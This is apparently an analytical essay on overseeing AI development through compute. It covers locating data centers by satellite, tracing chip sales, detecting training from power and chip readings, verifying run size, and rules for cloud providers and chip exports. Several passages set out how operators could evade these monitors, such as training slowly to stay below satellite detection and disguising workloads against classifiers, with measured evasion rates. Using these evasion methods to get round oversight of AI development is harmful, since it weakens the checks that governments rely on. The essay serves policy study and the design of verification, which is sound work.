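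The historian Gabriel Kolko, in *The Triumph of Conservatism* (1963), argues that the big packers benefited from federal inspection because the federal stamp helped them sell abroad and the rules weighed more heavily on their smaller competitors. But the packers fought hard over parts of the 1906 bill. One of their main objections was to a fee that would have made them pay for the inspectors, and they got taxpayers to pay instead. They seem to have wanted inspection if they did not have to pay for it. Their support resembles the mill owners' support for limits on hours, and it probably made the law easier to enforce. The 1906 act exempted retail butchers, and plants that sold only within their own state did not have to meet a federal standard until 1967.

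### Water

The US Clean Water Act of 1972 allows a more direct comparison, because it deals with large and scattered sources of the same kind of harm. A factory or sewage works that discharges waste through a pipe is a "point source". It needs a permit that limits what it may release, and it has to test its own discharge and report the results. An inspector can check those reports with a sample from the end of the pipe. Rain that washes fertilizer and manure off a field is "nonpoint" pollution. Farmers need no federal permit for it, and the law relies mainly on state plans and on subsidies for better practices. (Large feedlots, where thousands of animals stand in one place, count as point sources.)

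*Consequences of the Clean Water Act and the Demand for Water Quality* (2019), by David Keiser and Joseph Shapiro, analyzes 50 million pollution readings from 240,000 places. The share of US waters that were unsafe for fishing fell by 12 percentage points between 1972 and 2001. Some of the improvement came from federal grants to city sewage works, so the government was paying for cleaner discharges as well as requiring them. Pollution had also begun to fall before the Clean Water Act.

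The results for farm runoff are worse. Nitrate, much of which comes from fertilizer, feeds the algae that use up the oxygen in the Gulf of Mexico every summer. In *Nitrate in the Mississippi River and Its Tributaries, 1980 to 2008* (2011), Lori Sprague, Robert Hirsch and Brent Aulenbach adjusted for changes in river flow and found that nitrate rose by between 9 and 76 percent at five of the eight sites they studied and barely changed at the other three.

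Dispersal explains only part of this difference. Congress also chose to ask much less of farmers, who are a powerful lobby, than of factories, and stricter rules might well have helped. But a permit system would be harder to enforce on fields than on pipes. The amount of nitrate that leaves each field depends on the weather, the soil and when the farmer last spread fertilizer, so a regulator can find too much nitrate in a river without being able to tell whose it is.

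### What the inspectors could see

In the successful cases of beer, meat and water, officers could go to a fixed place and see or measure the physical thing that the law targeted, whether untaxed barrels, a diseased carcass or dirty water. Having large producers helped much less when one of these conditions was missing. Ships could land their cargo elsewhere, and a tax shelter has nothing physical to measure. In Chicago, inspectors who examined the carcasses could not vouch for the sausages. A data center is a fixed place with physical chips, but its product is information, and most of the harm that an AI model might do would happen elsewhere.

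## Can a regulator find the data centers that train the largest AI models?

A regulator can probably find most of the data centers that train the largest AI models. On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its public database of AI data centers covered 46 percent of the world's AI compute, though the share could be from about 30 to 79 percent. Its researchers work from satellite images, local permits, news and company announcements. A government with the legal power to enter buildings and demand documents ought to do better. But smaller sites are much harder to find, and a developer could cross the European Union's legal threshold in a building that looks like many others.

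### Four properties of compute

Sastry and colleagues made the first full case for overseeing AI through its hardware. They argue that regulators can detect computing power, restrict access to it and measure it, and that very few companies supply it.

Some researchers call AI computing power detectable because large training runs need so much of it in one place. They calculate that a machine Amazon had announced, with 20,000 H100 chips, would draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling. A data center for such a machine can cost billions of dollars, and its owner has to get permits and draw on the local power supply. The researchers accept that someone could hide a data center underground or inside another industrial plant. Underground data centers already exist, though as of 2024 nobody had shown that one could hold an AI supercomputer.

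Compute is excludable because a chip's owner can always shut it off, and while one customer is using a chip nobody else can. Algorithms are harder to restrict, as the US government found in the 1970s when it tried and failed to limit access to RSA, an encryption method. But only whoever has the chip can exclude others from using it, so a regulator can do so only if the owner obeys its orders or if it can block the chip's sale.

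Compute can be measured more precisely than a research team's talent, because an inspector can count chips and look up what each one can do. The usual unit, the H100 equivalent, is a little crude. Epoch AI calculates it by dividing a chip's advertised peak rate for 8-bit arithmetic (calculations on short, imprecise numbers) by the H100's, and its *AI Chip Sales* warns that real performance can differ from the specifications. This imprecision matters little if a regulator is trying to find a site with 100,000 chips.

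The supply chain is still concentrated, but less so at the design stage than it looked in 2024. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the market for data center graphics chips at over 90 percent. By January 2026, Nvidia accounted for just over 60 percent of all AI computing power, and Google and Amazon for most of the rest, according to *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's data. The two figures are not comparable because the older one excludes the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* finds that Google holds about a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022, and that about three quarters of Google's share comes from chips it designed. A regulator who asked only Nvidia for its customer list would therefore miss most of the compute held by Google, the largest owner.

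A regulator has fewer companies to ask further up the chip supply chain. TSMC, the main chip manufacturer, depends on lithography machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes. Ownership of AI compute has become more concentrated. By Epoch AI's count, the five largest owners held 71 percent at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent at the start of 2024. Meanwhile, total AI compute grew about 3.3-fold a year, as Emberson found in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*.

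### How large a building does a regulator have to find?

Whether a regulator can find these data centers depends on which training runs the law covers. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties have applied since August 2025.

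California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train AI models with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP. They must publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish a safety framework. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the same threshold and required developers to report such training runs, and the results of their safety tests, to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

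The EU and California laws regulate the company that trains the model, wherever its chips are, and rely on the company to report that it has crossed their thresholds. Finding the data center is a way to check that report. Biden's order went further by requiring owners of very large clusters to report their location and computing power. It applied to clusters capable of $10^{20}$ operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 reached roughly that size in September 2024, four months before the order was revoked.

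Some arithmetic turns these thresholds into buildings. An H100 can perform about $10^{15}$ operations per second. In training it spends much of its time waiting for data and for other chips, so suppose that it manages 40 percent of that. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so one chip performs

$$10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 7.8 \times 10^{6} \approx 3.1 \times 10^{21} \text{ FLOP}.$$

A run of $10^{26}$ FLOP therefore needs about 32,000 chips. Each H100 draws 700 watts. Epoch AI multiplies this by 1.82 to account for the other parts of the server and network, and by 1.14 for cooling and other losses in the building. The result is a little over 1.4 kilowatts per chip. The whole run needs about 45 megawatts, which is more than twice the capacity of a typical new data center in 2023.

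| Size of run | Time taken | H100s needed | Power needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{26}$ FLOP | 90 days | 32,000 | 45 MW |
| $10^{26}$ FLOP | 1 year | 7,900 | 11 MW |
| $10^{25}$ FLOP | 90 days | 3,200 | 4.5 MW |
| $10^{25}$ FLOP | 1 year | 790 | 1.1 MW |

Satellites can reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify agreements on AI. A developer training at a normal pace needs a site well above that limit to cross California's threshold, but only 4.5 megawatts to cross the EU's, which would fit in an ordinary commercial facility. Training more slowly also makes a site harder to detect, because it requires less power. A run of $10^{26}$ operations spread over a year would need 11 megawatts, just above the size satellites can reliably detect. Few companies would accept the delay, because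 their competitors would be training better models in the meantime, but a group hiding from a ban might.

The power a training run needs also depends on the type of chip. An H100 and its share of the server take about 1.3 kilowatts before cooling. At Colossus 2, SpaceX's newer site in Memphis, Epoch AI's figures imply about 0.85 kilowatts for the same computing power, so the 90-day run of $10^{26}$ operations would need 27 megawatts instead of 41. At a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia, the figure is about 2.1 kilowatts, and the run would need 67 megawatts. A developer who has to use less efficient chips is therefore easier to spot.

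### Counting fans

Epoch AI identifies data centers by their rows of cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation. A large building with trucks and loading bays along its sides is more likely to be a warehouse. After reading that Amazon was building somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, the researchers looked for freshly cleared land and found buildings that matched an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. While searching Ohio for part of a Meta site, they also found new Amazon and Microsoft sites.

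Cooling equipment also indicates a site's size, because nearly all the electricity that chips use becomes heat. At a Google site in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each, measured the fans at 5.5 meters across, and estimated that the towers could remove 210.5 megawatts of heat. The water flow listed in a permit implied almost exactly the same capacity.

Permits can help a regulator estimate a data center's power capacity. In the United States, a data center normally needs an air quality permit because its backup generators burn diesel, and the application often lists every generator and its capacity. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had estimates of each building's power from six sources. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

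Epoch AI's cooling model gave estimates between 77 and 118 percent of the other figures available for comparison. Epoch AI expects an estimate of the computing hardware's power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. These results make the model look somewhat more accurate than it is, because the researchers adjusted it using some of the same figures. They have also made large mistakes. They first estimated the power of Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin at 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of its size, because they mistook one kind of cooling unit for another.

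A regulator may have no permits to read for a site abroad. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* tracks a data center in Inner Mongolia, mostly through satellite images. Builders started clearing the land in October 2023. By June 2025 one building was complete, and its roof fans appeared as colored smears, a sign that they were turning, since many satellites record each color at a slightly different moment. Later images show water vapor above the cooling towers and cars parked outside a second building. By August 2026 three buildings were running, with an estimated 170 megawatts of computing hardware.

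*China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, an article on the Spanish technology site Xataka, describes the cross-checks. The cooling equipment on four buildings, one of them not yet in use, had a capacity of 286 megawatts. The substation could supply 304 megawatts and the backup generators 230, so the three figures agree fairly well. The images could not show the chips, so Epoch AI inferred them from what Huawei had been selling and estimated that they were equivalent to about 81,000 H100s.

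Some researchers doubt that satellite images can do this much. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says they are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other kinds. In late 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, co-authors of Sastry's paper, argued that the number of chips, their type and their power use were hard to determine from images. Epoch AI's results suggest that they were too pessimistic about power. They were more accurate about chips, although dense cooling is at least a clue. At Horinger, only two of the three zones have cooling on the scale that AI needs.

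*Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a report from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), describes Heim and Pilz's doubts and compares images of Colossus and a site in the United Arab Emirates with the companies' announcements. The images did not always match the announcements, and the report concludes that nobody should rely on official timelines and permits alone. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, a trivial expense for a government.

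Most of these successes involve sites that nobody was trying to hide. Huawei held a ceremony before it cleared the land at Horinger, and developers often publicize their largest clusters. Measuring a known building to within 40 percent does not show that a regulator could find a secret one. Some buildings are already hard to identify from outside, though not by design. Amazon's standard building has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet it can house tens of thousands of the company's chips. Epoch AI expects that design to become less practical as chips run hotter. An operator could also put a few thousand chips into an existing building in a city, where there would be no cleared land or new roof to notice.

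Other methods might find a data center that someone is deliberately hiding. A working data center stays within a narrow range of temperatures all day, which infrared cameras may pick up, and governments already have ways to detect underground construction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that would restrict AI development, proposes visiting sites where power use is unusual. The number of places to visit is manageable. Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had between 335 and 1,325 known data centers of any kind above 10 megawatts. There must be more now, but that estimate is far below the 110,000 workplaces that Britain's factory inspectors had to cover in 1871.

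### Following the chips

A regulator could also start from sales records, because a chip's maker knows who paid for it. Epoch AI does not have those records, so it estimates chip sales from the makers' published revenue, analysts' estimates and news of large purchases. Most of its estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. They are most reliable for Nvidia, because Nvidia discloses the most, and least reliable for Amazon's chips.

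Even this rough method identifies the owners of most chips. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, but had found the buildings that housed only 15 percent of the total. It has since found many more. Its database grew from 13 sites in November 2025, all in the United States, to 96 a year later, with computing hardware that needs 15.1 gigawatts of power to run.

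A regulator with both lists could compare them. If a company has bought 100,000 chips and its known data centers have room for 60,000, the regulator should ask where the other 40,000 are. Victorian inspectors used employers' lists of out-workers in much the same way.

Most of the 4.5 million chips without a known owner probably belong to ordinary customers too small for Epoch AI to identify from public sources, and a government could demand the sellers' records. But 32,000 chips, less than 1 percent of those 4.5 million, are enough for a training run of $10^{26}$ FLOP in 90 days. Records that cover 99 percent of the world's chips could still leave out several clusters of that size.

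Resale and smuggling make the records less reliable. Chipmakers count a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers and resells them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leaves smuggled chips out of its estimates for China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the country's total at about 2.8 million H100 equivalents, but only to within an order of magnitude, because of smuggling and because Chinese companies also use chips in other countries. An estimate that uncertain is a poor basis for enforcement. According to the draft treaty, however, even a classified government project will probably have bought its chips through traceable channels at some point.

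*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests further checks. Data centers need many specialized parts besides AI chips, and the suppliers of those parts keep records too. Employees may talk, as they do in the model of tax evasion, and their testimony doesn't depend on the size of the building. Inspectors could also check the design of declared data centers, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with nuclear plants, to rule out hidden rooms of undeclared chips.

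### How long will large sites stay easy to find?

Some of the properties that Sastry and colleagues describe come from physics. Chips will always be objects that people can count, lock up or disconnect, and they will always turn electricity into heat. A gigawatt data center will be hard to hide in 2040 for the same reasons it is today.

The concentration of supply depends much more on the market. Google has already reduced its reliance on Nvidia, and Anthropic planned to buy large numbers of Google's chips in 2026, so a regulator would need Google's sales records too. ASML's position looks more durable, because its machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. China is building a separate supply chain that is still small. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory, a component that AI chips need, as Huawei in 2026, and 11 times as much in 2028.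 But even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of that memory in 2028, its output of computing power would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. Western sales records will probably continue to cover most of the world's AI compute for some years, but they will contain little information about chips that Huawei makes and sells at home.

How easily a regulator can detect a data center depends partly on its physical features and partly on how developers work. Detection helps only while training a dangerous model takes a lot of hardware in one place. That could change, because developers are learning to get more from each chip and to train across several sites.

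So far, the largest sites have been getting easier to find. The record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and Colossus 2 had the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s in November 2026. The record for power has doubled more slowly, every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, because newer chips are more efficient. Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, held that record with just over a gigawatt for its computing hardware alone.

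At the rates used above, Colossus 2 could complete a training run of $10^{26}$ FLOP in less than three days. A regulator who knows its exact location and power draw can't tell from that information whether it completed more than thirty such runs in the last 90 days or none.

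## Can an inspector tell what a data center is computing?

An inspector cannot tell what a data center is computing by looking at it, because the rows of cabinets look the same whatever the chips inside are doing. A factory inspector, by contrast, could walk into a mill late in the evening and see a child working at a machine. In a data center, the evidence is in the electrical activity of the chips, the operator's records and the memories of a few employees.

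Some of this evidence is easy to get, and some is still impossible to collect reliably. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty mechanisms for monitoring and controlling chips as deployable now, near-term (needing engineering but no new research), in need of research, or speculative. The table lists five questions an inspector might ask, from easiest to hardest to answer. Its readiness ratings are based mainly on Ansari's.

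| Question | Main evidence | Who holds it | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many chips are there? | Inventories, visits, location checks | Owner and chipmaker | Visits now, location checks near-term |
| Who is using them? | Contracts, bills, identity records | Cloud provider | Bills now, identity checks near-term |
| Are they training or serving a model? | Power use, network traffic, chip readings | Operator, or an inspector with a meter | Now if the operator cooperates, otherwise near-term |
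| How large was the run? | Chip-hours, signed logs, repeated samples of the work | Operator and developer | Rough limits now, proof needs research |
| What can the model do? | Tests of the model | Developer | Tests now, proof that they were honest needs research |

### Counting the chips and checking where they are

An inspector can count chips by ordinary means, walking along the racks with the owner's inventory and comparing a sample of serial numbers with the chipmaker's sales records. Concentration reduces the number of places to visit, as it did for the excise officers, but visits are still expensive. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar (2026) proposes reserving them for the riskiest exports because the US agency that enforces export controls has a small budget and outdated technology.

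Chips can also help confirm their own location. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a popular method. Suppose an exporter has declared that a chip is in Malaysia. A trusted server in Singapore sends the chip a message, the chip replies with a digital signature that proves its identity, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 3,000 kilometers in ten milliseconds. Since the signal has to travel both ways, a chip that replies within ten milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometers away, which rules out mainland China. A slow reply proves much less, because the network may have caused the delay.

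*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank IAPS, estimates that a scheme for verifying chips' locations would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The US Chip Security Act would require chips to have some kind of location check. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) allowed this check to be done through audits, certificates from a US company that keeps control of the chips, or timed messages. The Act was not yet law in early December 2026, but Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill.

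The chip industry's trade association called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable. But Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that, according to a sponsor of the bill, Nvidia's representatives told him privately that of course the company could comply. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* objects that built-in checks could weaken the chips' security and might not work at scale. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies that prototypes already run on H100s and that chips already transmit readings of their temperature and power. The prototypes are evidence that the checks can be built, but they don't show how well the checks would work on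 millions of chips.

Even if an inspector could verify exactly where a chip is, they still wouldn't know who is using it or what for. Cloud providers already have useful records of who is using their chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), which draws on interviews with six providers, finds that they record which chips each customer uses and for how long, because they bill for it. Customers can hardly falsify those figures, but they can more easily give a false name, which is one of the problems that renting creates.

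### Training or serving?

Training and inference use the same chips differently. In training, the chips run the model on data, work backward through it to calculate how each weight should change, and then update the weights. The backward step takes about twice as much arithmetic as the first. Inference needs only the first step. In a large training cluster, all the chips also pause at the same time, about once a second, to exchange results, so the whole building's power use rises and falls at regular intervals. Inference doesn't produce this pattern because customers' requests arrive at irregular times.

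Workload classification means training a program on labeled examples to recognize these differences. *Governing Through the Cloud* describes classifiers that reached 95 percent accuracy on data from an MIT computing system. But researchers in this field mostly ran the jobs themselves, on a few kinds of hardware. An error rate of one in twenty is also high if an error can lead to a report to a regulator. In April 2026 Ansari noted that nobody had systematically tested classifiers against operators who disguise their work, or published a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use. Three studies have since begun to fill those gaps. They took measurements at different distances from the chip, which affects how much an inspector has to trust the operator.

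The closest measurements come from the chip itself. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) collected nine readings a second, such as power, temperature and memory use, from 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia chip models. Their classifier was 98.2 percent accurate at telling training from other work and wrongly flagged about 3 percent of that other work. They then spent five rounds disguising training and improving the classifier. It caught an average of 95 percent of jobs of kinds it had not seen before, disguised or not, but only 43 to 87 percent when the evader had studied the classifier's inner workings.

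Training spread over several chips was easier to catch, at 99.6 percent or better. This is good news for inspectors of large sites, although the largest machine in the experiment had eight chips. The main weakness is that the operator's own software delivers the readings, so the results hold only if the chips can stop their owner from tampering with the readings.

An inspector could identify what a chip is computing by putting a sensor on its power cables. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) did this with a single H200 chip, making 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 jobs unrelated to AI. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy, even on models it had not seen. The chip's weight updates were especially easy to recognize. They also tested four ways to disguise a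 workload, each time training the classifier on the other three. It caught three of the disguises at least 99 percent of the time, but caught the fourth only 48 to 88 percent of the time until they added a rule aimed at it. At a site with 100,000 chips, installing and guarding a sensor for each one would be a large job.

A single meter for the whole building would be much cheaper. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated one that takes at least two readings a second, and used the readings to detect the regular power fluctuations of training. Their method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training in five-minute recordings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. A day has 288 five-minute periods, so a site doing no training would set off about three false alarms a day. With a full day of recordings, the method detected at least 87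 percent of runs under the most effective disguise they found, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent. In small tests, that disguise roughly doubled or tripled the compute the operator needed, and in the worst case nearly quadrupled it.

This is probably the most encouraging result for overseeing concentrated sites, but also the least tested, because the power data came from a model instead of a real data center. Other computing work with a similar pattern of power use would also trigger the alarm.

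The line between training and inference is becoming less clear. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and the training process strengthens whatever worked. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, reports that most of the time goes into generating the attempts rather than updating the weights. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour et al., 2026) notes that developers often generate them with the same software that serves customers, although the work arrives in batches the developer controls. Much of a training run may therefore resemble inference. A law that applies to training has to specify whether generating these attempts counts as training, which no sensor can determine.

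### How large was the run?

For a small customer, the bill may be enough. Someone who rented 5,000 H100s for 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds, can't have performed more than

$$5{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 2.6 \times 10^{6} = 1.3 \times 10^{25} \text{ FLOP},$$

even if every chip ran at full speed without a pause. This rules out a run on those chips above California's threshold of $10^{26}$ FLOP, and nobody has to look at the work. It doesn't rule out one above the European Union's threshold of $10^{25}$. At Colossus 2, which could pass California's threshold in days, the same calculation is almost useless. Concentration makes this question harder in one respect: the larger the site, the less its capacity reveals about any one run.

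An inspector at a large site needs an account of what the chips did and a way to check it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides the problem into checking that the declared jobs were as described and checking that the site ran no other jobs.

Signed records from the chips could do both. The chip would start only with approved system software, which would log each job and sign the log with a secret key that the owner can't read. The inspector could then add up the logs and ask about any hours they didn't cover. Chips already have versions of the necessary security features, but these features have a poor record. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of similar technology. Manufacturers usually can't repair a flaw in the hardware after a chip has left the factory, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

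Ansari puts a trustworthy built-in meter in the research category and cites an estimate that it would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread. If chipmakers started now, the chips would be widespread some time between 2032 and 2034.

Another approach is to repeat small parts of the training:

1. During training, the developer saves copies of the weights at intervals and gives the inspector a digital fingerprint of each copy. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the weights, but it would no longer match if anyone changed them.
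2. The inspector later picks a few intervals at random.
3. A computer that both sides trust starts from one saved copy, repeats the training on the recorded data, and checks that the result roughly matches the next copy.
4. Power meters help the inspector judge whether the declared jobs account for nearly all the work the site did.

This could work with existing chips, but it also needs more research, and the last step has a margin of error. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests using such methods where a small fraction of undeclared compute is not a major concern. At the largest sites, however, even a small fraction is a lot of compute. One percent of Colossus 2 is equivalent to about 11,000 H100s, which could pass the EU's threshold in less than four weeks at the training speed assumed earlier.

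### What can the model do?

Even an exact count of FLOP would be only a rough guide to what a model can do, so someone would still have to test it. Ansari notes that developers can improve a model after its main training, transfer abilities to it from a larger model, or let it do more computation for each answer.

Hardware checks can help show that the tests were conducted honestly, for example that the developer submitted the same model it trained. The UK's AI Security Institute has used security features in existing chips to pilot confidential safety tests with Anthropic. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes a mathematical proof that a particular model achieves a claimed score on questions chosen by an auditor. The computation this proof requires does not grow with the length of training. But a test score can miss whatever made the model dangerous, a problem that *Verifying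 International Agreements on AI* warns about for technical rules in general.

Having few developers helps an inspector tell what a data center is computing more than having few sites does. Having few sites barely helps, because the tests are the same whether the developer trained the model in one hall or ten.

Employees could help with all five questions, and whistleblower programs and interviews need no new technology. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes showing staff, in confidence, some of what their employer has told the inspectors, and having staff meet the inspectors regularly so that anyone who spots a false claim can report it. As with exposing tax fraud, success would depend on how many people know the truth and how loyal they are to the company. The people who know what a model is for may work for a tenant and never visit the data center.

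### Inspecting without taking the secrets

Sastry and colleagues warn that overseeing compute could threaten personal privacy and leak commercial and strategic secrets. A developer's code, data and weights are among its most valuable possessions. Cloud providers usually can't look at their customers' code and data, by design, so an inspector can't get them from the provider. The objection is stronger between rival governments, because an inspector from one might spy on the other.

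One reply is to collect only rough physical measurements. Rahman and Tajdari stress that their readings contain no weights, data or code, but Gargiulo and Kulp cite other researchers who have worked out a model's structure, and even users' text, from indirect signals. A meter that reads a whole building's power twice a second presumably reveals far less than a fast sensor on every chip, so companies may most readily accept the method that gives the least accurate view of each chip.

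A second reply is to let the inspector run tests without seeing what is being tested. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a small computing cluster that both sides guard. The inspector's side supplies and secures the machines, so that the developer can't rig the result. The developer's side controls what leaves the room and may let out only the word "pass" or "fail". Both sides would also examine the designs of any cameras and sensors and take apart a random sample of the devices.

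Zero-knowledge proofs would go further, by proving mathematically that a computation happened as claimed while revealing nothing else about it. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that for inference with frontier models, the extra computing and delay are still orders of magnitude too great for commercial use. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is substantially harder to prove, because it is much longer and more complex, often involves randomness, and consists of steps that each depend on the ones before.

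Exempting small-scale computing would also limit the intrusion. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that leaving out data centers too small for large-scale training is highly desirable, but that it is difficult because developers can do increasingly more with less compute.

Secrecy seems a weaker objection to a national regulator than to a foreign inspector. Tax offices already hold companies' accounts, and a government can punish its own officials for leaking them. A regulator can also start by checking bills and a power meter, without access to code. Rival states have no common court to punish a leak, so they would depend much more on methods that still need research.

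### When the checks leave doubt

An inspector who can't tell what a data center's chips are computing can still check that they are switched off. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would require operators to switch chips off wherever the available checks could not give enough assurance about their use, and inspectors would confirm that the chips stayed off.

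Concentration clearly makes oversight easier. *How to Catch a GPU* points out that an operator can cut the power to every chip in a building from a single point. It also argues that as dangerous models need less compute, hidden sites become harder to find, but monitoring a known site does not become fundamentally harder, although there will be more sites to pay to monitor.

Switching off a site the size of Colossus 2 would idle the equivalent of more than a million H100 chips and interrupt whatever services ran there. A government would hesitate to do that over an ambiguous power reading, so the threat of a shutdown is more credible under a treaty with strict limits than under ordinary regulation.

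Governments could instead make the rule easier to check, as Parliament did when it fixed the mills' hours. The draft treaty suggests limiting the speed of the links between chips, so that a cluster could serve customers but could not easily train a large model. An inspector would then check the wiring instead of working out what the chips are computing. Ansari considers limits built into the chips speculative, and notes that they may not stay useful for long because developers are learning to train models over much slower connections.

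## What changes when computing power is rented from a distance?

Renting separates the people who use AI chips from the place where the chips are. A researcher in Shanghai can open an account with a reseller in Singapore. The reseller rents chips from a second company, which keeps them in a third company's building in Malaysia.

Remote users of computing power are scattered and hard to identify, but they must go through the company that rents out the chips. This provider requires an account, bills for every hour of use, and can end the service. Parliament put Victorian manufacturers in a similar position in 1891, when it required them to list their out-workers, the people who worked for them off the premises. How much this arrangement helps an overseer depends on what the law requires of the provider, and for most of the 2020s US law required very little.

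### The provider as gatekeeper

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government require cloud providers to run know-your-customer checks on customers who rent enough compute to train a frontier model. These checks come from banking, where a bank has to establish who its client is and who controls that client. Providers would keep records and report high-risk customers.

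They argued that this would be more precise than controls on chip sales. An exporter can't recall a chip it has sold, but a cloud provider can limit how much compute each customer gets and suspend the service at any time. Closing one account is also much less drastic than cutting the power to a building, because it doesn't affect the other customers. A government might therefore be more willing to have one customer suspended than to switch off Colossus 2.

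However, the provider can't take back what the customer has already made. At the training speed assumed earlier, a customer with 100,000 H100s could finish a run of $10^{25}$ FLOP in about three days and download the weights before the first monthly bill arrived. The provider therefore has to check customers of that size before the job starts.

*Governing Through the Cloud* describes how providers could help a regulator by keeping AI systems secure, keeping records, verifying what customers are doing, and enforcing the rules. It also argues that such a scheme would have to become international to work well, because a customer who dislikes one country's checks can rent computing power in another.

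In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and make their foreign resellers do the same. Providers would also have had to tell the government when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The reporting duty rested on a Biden order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, before the department had finished the rule. The identity checks rested on an older order, which Trump had signed in 2021, so the revocation did not remove their legal basis.

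Since then the gatekeeper idea has advanced mostly in export law, where the narrower aim is to keep advanced computing away from certain countries. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes a May 2025 warning from the agency in charge, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). If a cloud provider trained AI models for companies headquartered in China, BIS warned, its suppliers should treat this as a sign of possible military-intelligence use or work on weapons of mass destruction. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* made customer checks against unauthorized remote access a condition for exporting some chips to China itself.

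### Renting in Southeast Asia

Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips provided the largest test of what happens when nobody makes the provider act. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), in October 2023 BIS restricted the export of advanced chips to other countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. The rule left unclear whether a chip was "for" a Chinese company that only rented time on it, so it appeared that Chinese companies could lawfully rent abroad what they could not buy.

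Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were soon regularly among the ten largest importers of advanced American AI chips, ranking well above what the size of their economies would suggest. Smugglers probably took some of these chips on to China, but there was less reason to smuggle chips that could be used remotely from there. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimated that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026.

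Chinese companies did not deceive the providers in this case. Renting seemed to be legal, so the companies had little reason to disguise themselves and the providers had little reason to question them closely. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how well a provider could spot a customer who was trying to hide. It does show that even a provider who knows everything about a customer won't turn it away without a reason.

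### The rule of November 2026

The US government supplied a reason with BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule, which binds companies while the agency is still collecting comments. It took effect on November 19, 2026, when the Federal Register published it.

A company needs a license to ship advanced AI chips, or servers that contain them, to a foreign data center if it knows that the data center gives or will give certain customers access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". These customers are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in any of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS decides each application case by case.

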